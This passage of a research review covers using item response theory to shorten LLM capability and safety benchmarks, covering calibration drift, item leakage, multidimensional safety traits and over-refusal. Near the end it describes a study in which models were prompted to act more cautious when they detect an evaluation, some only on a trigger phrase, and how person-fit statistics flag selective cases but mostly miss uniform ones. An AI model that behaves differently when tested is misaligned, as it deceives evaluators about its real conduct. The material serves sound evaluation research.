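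Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a random sample of twice the size. Their averages support this for stronger models but not for similar ones, where regression on 50 items had an error of 2.9 points and the plain average of 100 items had an error of 3.3 points. Doubling a random sample is still a practical alternative, because it is simple and needs no calibration data.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same pattern with a better selection method. Their method chooses items that predict the total score well but overlap little with one another, then fits a regression that can also use combinations of items. With 30 calibration models and a tenth of the items, it was the most accurate method for models similar to those used in calibration, with a typical error of 1.9 points, compared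 with 2.4 for the IRT method and 3.5 for a random sample. When they calibrated on the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%, its error rose to 11.4 points, compared with 4.3 for the IRT method and 3.8 for the random sample.

The rank agreement of Bowyer and colleagues' method also fell, from 0.84 to 0.51, while the random sample's stayed at about 0.76. Their method generally remained the best when they tested it on a model family missing from the calibration data. The main danger therefore seems to be models that are stronger than the calibration models, more than models from an unfamiliar family.

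Both of these studies tested fixed subsets. Adaptive tests should cope better with stronger models in one respect, because they can move on to harder items when a model keeps passing. But they depend on the same fitted parameters, and Hofmann and colleagues point out that all the items that every calibration model failed have effectively the same estimated difficulty. A model stronger than the calibration models reaches those items quickly, and their estimated difficulties can't be used to rank them. The ATLAS results don't settle whether adaptive tests work for such models, because Li and colleagues drew their test models at random from the same pool as the calibration models.

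An evaluator can reduce the risk by running each clearly stronger model on a random sample as well as on the selected items. If the two give very different estimates of the full score, the calibration is out of date. The evaluator can then run the new model on the full benchmark to get data for refitting the item parameters. Until then, the random sample gives the safer estimate.

### Item exposure

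Adaptive tests that always pick the most informative item tend to reuse the same items. If every test starts from θ = 0, every model gets the same first item, and models of similar ability will also share many later ones. A leak of a few frequently used items into training data could therefore distort many tests.

Leaked items distort the results of a short test more because each response has a larger effect on the ability estimate. In the worked example, the model failed the third item and had an estimated ability of 0.91. If it had memorised the answer and passed, the estimate would have been 1.55.

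Kipnis and colleagues tested how a leak would affect metabench scores by fine-tuning three Llama models on one version of the test. The models' scores on that version rose by 5.8 to 8.1 percentage points. When the researchers changed the order of the answer options, the gain was only 1.3 to 3.9 points. On a second version with different items, it was 0.4 to 3.3 points, some of which may be real improvement from practising the task. Having two versions with no items in common therefore makes a leak less harmful and easier to detect, because a model that has seen one version will score suspiciously well on it compared with the other.

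To vary the items it uses, ATLAS chooses at random among the five most informative ones at each step. At the strictest threshold, two models share on average 11% of their items on HellaSwag and 21% on GSM8K, whereas models tested on a fixed subset share all of them. The random choice usually reduces precision only slightly, because the fifth-best item in a large pool is nearly as informative as the best.

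This doesn't spread use across the whole bank, however. Li and colleagues report an average exposure rate of 3.9% for HellaSwag, meaning that the average item was given to 3.9% of the models. With 41 items per test and 5,600 in the bank, the average over all items would have to be 0.7%. The higher figure probably covers only the items given to at least one model, which would be about 1,060, or a fifth of the bank. ATLAS also always starts with the item whose difficulty is closest to 0, so every model gets that item. Choosing the first item at random would fix this, and limiting how often any item can appear would make the test use more of the bank.

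Kipnis and colleagues suggest having a language model reword the items, which makes exact memorisation less useful. Rewording can change an item's difficulty, so evaluators would need to test the new wording on several models before relying on the old parameters.

Keeping the pool private helps, but commercial models usually run on their developers' servers, so the developer receives the text of every item. Calibration exposes the whole pool this way before the first adaptive test. It is safer to assume that frequently used items will leak eventually and to keep some calibrated items in reserve. If a new model passes the old items much more often than its results on the reserve items predict, the evaluator should retire the old ones.

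## What safety benchmark items measure

Every selection rule described so far ranks items by how precisely they measure θ, whatever trait θ represents. That trait is fairly easy to guess on a mathematics benchmark, but passing a safety benchmark item can depend on a language model's willingness to refuse, its reasoning and what it has memorised. An item that measures one of these well may measure the others poorly.

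### Several traits in one model

Multidimensional IRT gives each respondent several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability. With two traits, the two-parameter model becomes

P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d),

where a higher d makes the item easier. With only one trait, d equals −ab, and this is the earlier formula in a different form.

Suppose a question about stereotypes has a discrimination of 0.3 on avoiding bias and 2 on reasoning, with an intercept of 0. A language model with an ability of 0 on both traits passes half the time. One extra unit of bias avoidance raises its chance of passing to 57%, while one extra unit of reasoning raises it to 88%. The question therefore mostly measures reasoning, even though it may look like a test of bias.

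In an exploratory fit of a multidimensional item response model, every item may depend on every trait. The researcher names each trait afterwards by looking at which items have large discriminations on it. The data don't determine the directions of the trait axes. Reversing the sign of the first trait, θ₁, and of every item's discrimination on it, a₁, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So does rotating the trait axes and the discriminations together, so two researchers could describe the same fit with different traits.

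In a confirmatory fit, the researcher decides in advance which items depend on which trait and sets the other discriminations to zero. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* favors this approach because a pattern fixed in advance is a hypothesis that can be tested against the data and rejected. A confirmatory fit also needs fewer parameters. With 400 items and three traits, an exploratory fit has about 1,200 discriminations to estimate, while a confirmatory fit with one trait per item has 400.

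Exploratory fits often fail on small datasets. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* reports two- and three-trait fits for 15 small benchmarks, and only two of the 30 fits came close to converging.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided fitting thousands of extra parameters by working in two stages. They first fitted an ordinary two-parameter model to each of their eight benchmarks, which gave each language model eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that reproduce the correlations between those estimates. This analysis included the 134 of the 192 language models that had a valid score on every item.

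One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. On one standard measure of fit, where 0.95 is the conventional minimum, two factors reached 0.88 and three reached 0.97. The table shows which benchmarks belong to each factor and how the study scored the responses:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | language model judges |
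| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | text-similarity measure, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | string matching |

Language models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so these benchmarks largely measure the same thing. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Models that are best at refusing harmful requests therefore tend to refuse too many harmless ones.

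The factor names are less well supported than the correlations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of which benchmarks go together, not as validated traits. Do-Not-Answer is grouped under truthfulness, which is odd because it consists of harmful requests, and AdvBench's direct requests are not especially contextual.

The scoring methods may also explain the grouping. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the first group, while string matching scored only the two in the third, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. String matching depends on particular phrases, so a tested model's usual wording could raise or lower both scores. Researchers could check this by rescoring both benchmarks with a language model judge and repeating the analysis. If AdvBench then joined the refusal factor, "contextual harm" would be at least partly an effect of scoring.

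The number of traits is also uncertain. As a check, the researchers fitted exploratory models directly to the responses to 5,055 items. They then used log-likelihood, which is higher for better predictions, to measure how well each fit predicted the responses of language models left out of the calibration. Adding a second trait improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by only 2,286. BIC was best with two traits. The researchers conclude that there are at least two traits and that the third is less certain.

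### Safety benchmarks that track reasoning

None of those eight benchmarks tests general reasoning, so the study could not show how much of a safety score comes from reasoning ability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The fit used no information about which questions came from reasoning benchmarks and which from safety benchmarks. It produced two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis.

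These are the correlations between benchmark scores and the two estimated abilities for some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject (jailbreaks) | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| XSTest (half harmful, half harmless requests) | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | −0.06 |
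| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The direction of an exploratory dimension is arbitrary. The size of a benchmark's correlation with the dimension matters, but the sign only shows which benchmarks correlate with it in the same direction. HarmBench's correlation of −0.90 therefore doesn't mean that safer language models do worse on HarmBench.

BBQ tests whether language models rely on stereotypes. One question, about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, requires keeping track of who did what. Across the 100 language models, general reasoning accounts for about 72% of the variance in BBQ scores (0.85 squared). Ai2 concludes that a low score may reveal more about a language model's reasoning than about its safety.

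That conclusion is reasonable, but the near-zero correlation with "safety" is weaker evidence than it looks. The benchmarks most strongly tied to that dimension mainly test whether language models resist jailbreaks and refuse harmful requests, so the correlation shows that BBQ has little to do with refusing. Avoiding bias could be a separate trait that doesn't appear as a dominant dimension because too few of the 16 benchmarks measure it. Developers may also have made their models more capable and less biased over the same period, which would produce a high correlation between BBQ and reasoning even if BBQ measured bias well.

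WMDP counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as the safe result. A weak language model does well because it doesn't know the answers, which explains the strong negative correlation between WMDP safety scores and reasoning. A developer could raise a language model's safety score on WMDP by making the model worse at everything.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, versus 70% for a method that used each language model's average on the benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking language models on held-out items. Ai2 cautions that all 100 language models were released by March 2025 and that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

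### Three kinds of item in HarmBench

A single benchmark can also measure more than one trait. Stewart and colleagues examined HarmBench because it was the only one of the four refusal datasets in HELM Safety that was not saturated. Their response matrix covers 81 language models and 398 items. Of these, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 put the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

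They fitted several IRT models to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%, repeating this with five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, where a lower score is better. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual result.

| IRT model | Traits | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
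| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 |
| Exploratory two-parameter | 2 to 10 | 0.282–0.287 |
| Confirmatory Rasch, by type of request | 3 | 0.263 |
| Confirmatory two-parameter, by type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| Confirmatory two-parameter, by topic of harm | 7 | 0.255 |

The best one-trait model has a log-loss of 0.322, which corresponds to a typical probability of 72% for the actual result. A model with three traits fixed in advance has a log-loss of 0.258, which corresponds to 77%, and it does better in all five splits. Using seven traits improves the predictions only slightly, so Stewart and colleagues prefer the simpler three-trait model.

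The first row of the table should probably be ignored. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training responses at least as well, but its reported AIC implies a much worse fit. The fitting procedure evidently missed the best solution. The two Rasch models give a cleaner comparison, and three traits also reduce log-loss substantially there, from 0.330 to 0.263.

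The exploratory models did worse than the confirmatory ones, which were given the type of each request, although the exploratory models were flexible enough to find the same three traits. With only 81 language models in the data, their extra discrimination parameters probably fitted noise.

The copyright items differ most from the rest. In the three-trait fit, the abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, while the copyright ability correlates with them at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, since a language model can't reproduce lyrics it never memorised, even if it doesn't refuse. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright questions were much less aligned with safety than the others.

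To see whether copyright accounted for the whole result, Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and compared a one-trait model with one that had separate traits for direct and contextual requests. Log-loss was 0.293 with one trait and 0.278 with two, and two traits were better in all five splits. The difference is much smaller than it was with the copyright items included, and they do not take it as proof of two distinct traits. It also depends on the one-trait, two-parameter model, which fitted the full set very badly. A better fit might narrow the difference.

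### Differential item functioning

If HarmBench measured a single trait, two language models with the same ability should have the same chance of passing any given item, whoever developed them. An item shows differential item functioning if it is easier for one group of models than for another after the groups are matched on ability, so a difference in average scores is not enough to show it. In the HarmBench study, closed language models passed 78% of items and open-weight ones passed 51%, but no item showed a clear difference between these groups after matching.

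Stewart and colleagues mainly used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which sorts language models into ability bands and compares the groups within each band. Suppose that in one band, 6 of 8 OpenAI models pass an item and 1 of 4 Anthropic models pass it. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for the first group and 1 to 3 for the second, so the odds ratio is 9. The method combines the bands with the formula

odds ratio = sum of (A × D / N) / sum of (B × C / N).

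In each band, A and B are the numbers of passes and failures in the first group, C and D are the same counts for the second group, and N is the total number of language models. A ratio near 1 means the item works the same way for both groups.

The study had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, so large ratios could easily occur by chance. To allow for this, the researchers simulated 5,000 response matrices without group differences and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of those simulated extremes.

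Among language models from two developers matched on a single HarmBench ability, 13 items were easier for one developer's models than for the other's. When the models were matched on ability for the relevant type of request, only 1 item showed such a difference. With a second method, based on logistic regression, the counts were 17 and 2.

A benchmark that mixes traits can produce this pattern even if none of its items are unusual. Suppose one developer's models are good at refusing direct requests but often reproduce lyrics, and another developer's models have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Two models with the same overall score, one from each developer, would have different chances of passing most items. Matching the models separately on direct requests and on copyright would remove the differences.

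Stewart and colleagues caution that their result is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. They estimated the separate abilities from the same items they were testing, so if every copyright item were easier for Anthropic models for some irrelevant reason, those models would get a higher copyright ability and the method would not detect the problem. Models from the same developer are also not independent respondents.

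The drop from 13 items to 1 also partly reflects the strict threshold. At a looser threshold, the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 94 of the 398 items under the single score and 50 under the three separate scores, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Separating the types of request therefore removed about half of the flags, but more remained than chance would explain.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies the same idea to rankings of language models with nearly equal scores. It adjusts for several abilities before looking for differences between model families, and keeps each owner's models together when splitting the data for fitting and testing.

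### Choosing items for one trait at a time

An item's discrimination is relative to a trait. The stereotype question from earlier has a discrimination of 0.3 on avoiding bias and 2 on reasoning. A second question might have 1.2 on avoiding bias and 0 on reasoning. If most of the pool depends on reasoning and the two traits are uncorrelated, θ in a one-trait fit will mostly reflect reasoning. The estimated discrimination will then be close to 2 for the first question and close to 0 for the second.

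An evaluator who selects items by information would keep the first question and drop the second, even though the second gives 16 times as much information about bias for a respondent with an even chance of passing each. The shortened test would still agree well with the full benchmark because both mostly measure reasoning, so the usual check would not reveal the mistake.

Hofmann and colleagues' check against a second benchmark is also harder to apply to safety. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* calls such a check ill-posed because safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm. It is better to first decide which traits matter, then calibrate and select items separately for each. Ai2's results suggest including some reasoning benchmarks in the calibration data to find out which safety items mainly measure reasoning, even if the final test contains only safety items.

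It also matters whether combined benchmarks score a trait in the same direction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to reproduce the resulting ranking with 25 adaptively chosen items. The rank correlation was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard's scoring so that all three benchmarks rewarded refusal.

The reversed average is easier to measure but a poor definition of safety, because a language model that refused every request would get the highest possible score. The original average at least rewards answering harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

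### Propensities that can be too low or too high

Refusal is a propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that ordinary IRT suits capabilities, because more of a capability should never hurt, but does not suit propensities. In their example, a respondent chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15, but an overly cautious respondent takes the $10 and an overly reckless one takes the 1% chance.

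Their alternative gives each item an ideal band from b_l to b_u and multiplies two logistic curves, one for each limit:

P(pass) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)).

The constant A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. The slope a′ is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to 50% at both limits. If b_u is infinite, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model. Psychometricians have long used similar curves, called ideal-point or unfolding models, to measure attitudes.

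The item about money has a band from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a basic slope of 1, a respondent at θ = −1 always passes. The chance of passing falls to 90% at θ = 0, 54% at θ = 1 and 17% at θ = 2, and it falls equally towards the reckless end. A failure alone doesn't show whether the respondent was too cautious or too reckless, so an evaluator needs items with different bands to tell.

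Fixing the maximum at exactly 1 means that a respondent in the middle of a band can never fail the item. If a judge wrongly marks one of its answers as a failure, the estimate has to move away from the true value. A slip parameter would fix this.

The objection is right about overall scores, which are best at a moderate willingness to refuse, but ordinary IRT can still model refusal. More willingness to refuse (θ) never hurts on a clearly harmful request and never helps on a harmless one, so each item can have an ordinary curve, with positive discrimination (a) for harmful requests and negative discrimination for harmless ones. Suppose half the items are harmful requests with a = 2 and difficulty b = −1, and the other half are harmless requests with a = −2 and b = 1. A language model at θ = 0 passes 88% of both kinds. One at θ = 3 passes nearly all the harmful requests but only 2% of the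 harmless ones, for an average of 51%, and one at θ = −3 has the same average. The average is highest in the middle, even though the pass rate on each item only rises or only falls with θ. The two-sided model is necessary only when language models at both extremes tend to do badly on the same item, as they do on the choice between gambles.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their method on twelve language models and four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions without enough knowledge. GPT-4.1 used written rubrics to assign a band to each item, so the method needs no calibration group. The researchers then used system prompts to push each language model towards each of seven levels of every propensity, from −3 to 3. The requested and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of language model and propensity.

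This shows that the estimates respond to deliberate changes, but they can also depend heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.2 had an estimated risk aversion of −2.79 without a system prompt and 1.33 when instructed in a system prompt to be unbiased, although the second estimate came from a poor fit. A safety evaluator would need to measure the propensity with the system prompt that users will encounter.

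The researchers also tested whether propensities help predict which items a language model will pass. They trained a classifier on 18 ratings of the capabilities each item requires, then added the propensity bands. The bands raised the average AUC by 0.019 on benchmarks absent from the training data, and AUC improved for 10 of the 12 language models. On new items from benchmarks in the training data, the gain was only 0.0015, which could be chance. Replacing each band with its midpoint made predictions slightly worse on benchmarks absent from the training data. One reason is that the midpoint is 0 both for items that require exact neutrality and for items to which the propensity is irrelevant. These comparisons support recording both limits of the band, but they don't test the shape of the two-sided curve, because the classifier didn't use it.

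The propensity battery by Romero and colleagues applies the approach to 8,376 synthetic items. One language model wrote each item for an intended band, and a second assigned the item a band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Both models used the same rubrics, so their agreement shows that the rubrics are fairly consistent but does not show that the bands are correct. The study did not estimate the propensities of any AI system.

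Every intended band in the battery extends to one end of the scale, so each item penalises only one extreme. Ordinary item curves with positive or negative discrimination should fit these items about as well as two-sided curves within that scale. Fitting both to real responses would show whether the two-sided curves are worth the extra complexity.

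## Shorter safety tests and checks on individual models

Once an evaluator has calibrated the items of a safety benchmark, they can try to reproduce its results with far fewer items. The item curves also predict how a model of a given ability should respond to each item, so they can help identify a model whose responses don't fit those predictions. Researchers tried both uses on safety benchmarks in 2026.

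### Reproducing the ranking on six benchmarks

For each of six benchmarks, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* repeatedly set aside ten language models, calibrated the items on the others, and ranked the ten with a shortened test. It compared this ranking with the full benchmark's ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation averaged over 70 to 100 random splits. With ten models, a correlation of 0.91 means a model's rank is typically off by about 1.2 places, and 0.74 means about 2.1 places.

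The table shows how many adaptively chosen items it took to reach 0.90, and how well other methods did with the same number of items. The fixed subset was chosen by the greedy rule described earlier. The last column gives the better of two random baselines, one scored by pass rate and the other by estimated ability.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
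| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Six items per model were enough on AIR-Bench, 99.9% fewer than the full benchmark. But AIR-Bench is so redundant that 38 random items, less than 1% of the benchmark, already gave 0.93. The researchers think it has only a few highly discriminating items, which a careful selection uses up quickly. On Anthropic Red Team, where most models score close to the maximum, random selection needed more than 260 items to match careful selection.

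Fixed subsets were at most 0.05 behind adaptive tests, a small price for a test that every model can take in one batch.

Random items did as well as chosen ones on HarmBench and much better overall on SafetyBench. With 19 SafetyBench items, adaptive testing had an agreement of about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random selection. But adaptive testing was still at 0.70 with 68 items and reached only 0.82 with over 3,000, while random selection reached 0.90 with about 556. Ability estimates from over 3,000 random items gave an agreement of 0.97, so the problem must lie mainly in which items the adaptive test chose.

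The calibration is one likely cause, because only 29 models took SafetyBench. That left 19 to calibrate 11,435 items, so many items must have looked highly discriminating by chance. The adaptive test may also have concentrated on a narrow range of difficulty. A fixed subset that drew equally from four difficulty groups reached 0.84 with 68 items.

A shorter test can also cut the cost by a large percentage but save little money. The researchers spent about $100 to run all 29 models on SafetyBench and WMDP, a total of 12,708 multiple-choice items per model. Shortening a test matters more when each response needs a human judge or an expensive model.

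### Spread of discrimination

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* proposes a quick way to predict which benchmarks will benefit from careful item selection. The predictor is the coefficient of variation of a benchmark's item discriminations, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean.

Suppose nine items have a discrimination of 1 and a tenth has a discrimination of 3. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.5. For a respondent whose ability matches the difficulty of all ten items, the tenth gives as much information as the other nine together. An evaluator who can run only one item should run that one, but choosing at random would select it one time in ten. If all ten items had the same discrimination, the ratio would be 0 and a random choice would be as good as any other.

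The ratio was 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests, 0.61 for HarmBench, 0.69 for Anthropic Red Team, 0.92 for AIR-Bench, 0.93 for SafetyBench and 0.97 for WMDP. AIR-Bench fits the prediction, and SafetyBench fits it for very short tests. But SimpleSafetyTests has the lowest ratio, and adaptive selection beat random selection there by 0.16, almost as much as on AIR-Bench. WMDP has the highest ratio, but adaptive selection's advantage was only 0.04, and HarmBench has a moderate ratio but showed no advantage. The researchers call the ratio a rule of thumb and accept that it misses other factors, but with these exceptions among only six benchmarks, it doesn't seem reliable enough to act on.

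The ratio ignores difficulty, but a highly discriminating item is no use if its difficulty is far from the ability of every model under test. The ratio also treats estimated discriminations as true values, and the two benchmarks with the highest ratios are the two with only 29 models. Holding out some models and comparing the chosen items with random ones directly is safer.

### Ten, 25 and 50 items

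Fonseca Rivera and colleagues judged short tests mainly by how accurately they predicted the full-benchmark score. They calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. They used the same regression for the random subsets of items as for the chosen items, so any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of items.

About ten adaptively chosen items predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% lower error than ten random items. Ten items make up between 0.8% and 3.4% of each of these benchmarks. With 25 items, the error was 4–21% lower than with random selection. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

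Most of the saving therefore comes from using a short test, and much less from choosing the items well. If the error of a random subset is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, about 15 to 23 random items would do as well as the ten adaptive ones. That difference matters if each item takes a lot of time or money to run. Otherwise, it is hard to justify calibrating on more than a hundred models just to avoid running a dozen extra prompts.

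Adaptive selection kept its advantage for longer on the average of all eight benchmarks (with OR-Bench-Hard reversed). With 25 items, its error was 22% lower than that of random selection, which needed about 55 items to reach the same error. Beyond 100 items, the two methods were about equally accurate.

The researchers also built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. The error was 0.047 for refusal strictness, compared with 0.062 for random items, and 0.041 for truthfulness, compared with 0.048. For contextual harm, the errors were almost the same, at 0.065 and 0.067. A blog post by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describes these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. That can't be right, because the refusal test's rank correlation with the full results was 0.94, which implies an error of about a third of a standard deviation. The figures make more sense as errors on a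 scale from 0 to 1, or roughly five percentage points. A 25-item test can therefore distinguish a model that usually refuses harmful requests from one that often complies, but not two models with scores of 80% and 83%.

Both studies split their models at random, so the test models were about as strong as the calibration models. On capability benchmarks, the IRT method from tinyBenchmarks lost its advantage over a random sample when the new models were clearly stronger than the calibration models. Nobody has yet reported the same comparison for safety benchmarks, where new models could also differ because developers have changed how they train refusals.

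### Two results for HarmBench

Chosen items beat random ones on HarmBench in one study but not in the other, most likely because the studies used different items. The leaderboard data in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* cover all 400 items, including 100 requests for copyrighted text. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues probably left out the copyright requests, because they kept 296 items, of which 196 are direct requests, and the remaining 100 is about the number of contextual requests.

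Copyright items partly measure what a model has memorised, and Stewart and colleagues found that a single trait fits HarmBench badly when these items are included. An adaptive test that tracks a single trait favours items that discriminate well on that trait, so it may choose few copyright items, even though they make up a quarter of the full score. A random sample of 17 items would include about four copyright items.

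The studies also measured success differently. One compared rankings and the other compared predicted scores, and a test can predict scores more accurately without changing the order of the models.

Prompts and grading can differ between versions of HarmBench too. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page from the Stanford lab's collection of response matrices, the leaderboard sends each request to the model directly, while the original benchmark wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack, and the two use different graders. A calibration from one version may not carry over to the other.

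*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* offers another explanation, that HarmBench is easy to shorten because the models differ little from one another. The reverse seems true, since wide differences make models easy to rank with almost any items. If the models had nearly equal scores, 17 random items could not rank them with a correlation of 0.92. By a rough calculation, a correlation that high requires a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points between models.

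### Keeping a tenth of the questions

Ai2 shortened its 16 safety and reasoning benchmarks by keeping the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones and preserving a mix of difficulties. Keeping 10% of the questions gave nearly the same results for which models were stronger on the underlying abilities, and keeping 50% often matched the full benchmark's measure of those abilities even more closely.

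This is weaker evidence than a test on new benchmarks would be, because Ai2 chose the questions from the same 16 benchmarks it used to fit BenchMIRT. A tenth of the 34,000 questions is also about 3,400, or roughly 200 per benchmark, which is more than most of the short tests in the other two studies needed.

The plain average still ranked models slightly better on randomly held-out questions. The two results are compatible because held-out questions reflect everything the benchmark measures, including quirks that have little to do with safety or reasoning. The average includes those quirks, while BenchMIRT tries to filter them out. An evaluator who only wants to predict a benchmark score can use the average, and keep the more complicated BenchMIRT for finding out which questions depend on which ability.

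### What a short test cannot show

A short test can't put a useful upper limit on the rate of rare failures. A model that responds dangerously to 1 in 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of passing all ten items in a random sample. Even if the items are randomly sampled, ten passes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the calculation used earlier for easy items. Adaptively chosen items give no such bound.

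*CalibratedRubric* (2026), which selects criteria for grading open-ended answers, argues that a safety-critical evaluation should be concerned with the chance that a costly violation goes unnoticed. It suggests choosing criteria to minimise

expected loss = sum of (loss from a violation × chance of a false pass),

while still covering the necessary topics. Suppose a false pass on a minor policy violation costs 1 unit and has a probability of 20%, while a false pass on help with a biological weapon costs 1,000 units and has a probability of 1%. The expected losses are 0.2 and 10, so the evaluator should work on the second problem first, even if the criterion for the first separates models better. This remains a proposal, because current benchmarks don't supply the losses.

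As with capability benchmarks, a short safety test inherits the full benchmark's weaknesses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that matching a benchmark's results with fewer items is not evidence that those results predict how safely a model behaves in use. They also caution that the chosen items may become less informative as new models appear. Both safety studies used single prompts, so they provide little evidence about agents that take many steps and use tools.

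Short tests are better suited to frequent checks between full evaluations. A developer could run one on every training checkpoint, or after changing a system prompt or compressing a model to cut its running costs. A large change in the result would be a reason to run the full benchmark.

### Person-fit

Person-fit measures how plausible a respondent's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of two easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of two hard ones. The probability that it passes the easy items and fails the hard ones is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The probability of the reverse is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Both patterns have two passes, so they get the same benchmark score and, if the items have equal discrimination, the same ability estimate.

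The usual statistic, l_z, starts with the log-likelihood l of the responses, which is the sum of ln P for each passed item and ln(1 − P) for each failed one. It then compares l with the value expected at that ability:

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l.

In the example, the ordinary pattern has an l_z of 0.7 and the reversed pattern has an l_z of −6.0.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. They created such models by using system prompts to announce an evaluation and request maximum caution. They call this sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance, but here the prompts made the models look safer than they normally are.

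The extra caution applied either to every item, only to the harm category on which the model was weakest, or only to prompts that contained a trigger phrase. The researchers flagged a run if its l_z was at or below −0.87. Of 171 ordinary models, 10% fell below this threshold, so the false-positive rate is 10%. The table gives the number of flagged runs for three wordings of the system prompt:

| Wording | One category | Trigger phrase | Every item |
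|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Total | 28 of 31 (90%) | 29 of 30 (97%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Person-fit statistics detect selective caution well because a selectively cautious model passes hard items in one category but still fails easier ones in others. If the model is more cautious on every item, its responses look like those of an ordinary model with higher ability.

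The totals are small. Even if the 31 runs were independent, the 90% detection rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 98%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the same few models seem to appear under all three wordings.

A flag is a reason to look more closely at a model, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently under test. If 5 of 100 models are selectively cautious, person-fit at these rates would flag four or five of them, along with nine or ten ordinary models, so only about a third of the flags would be correct. Evaluators can choose a stricter threshold if re-examining ordinary models takes a lot of work, but they will then miss more of the selectively cautious ones.

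The threshold has to be estimated from real models' results. If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, its 10th percentile would be −1.28. In the study it was −0.87, which means ordinary models varied less at the low end than a normal distribution predicts. An evaluator who used −1.28 as the threshold would therefore have flagged fewer runs.

Checking person-fit also requires different items from an adaptive test. An adaptive test favours items the model has an even chance of passing, where neither result is surprising. An evaluator checking the response pattern has to include some items the model should almost certainly pass and some it should almost certainly fail. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got nearly the same detection rates for the plain wording with 100 randomly chosen direct requests from HarmBench as with all 196, so the check does not need the whole benchmark.

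### Ability shift

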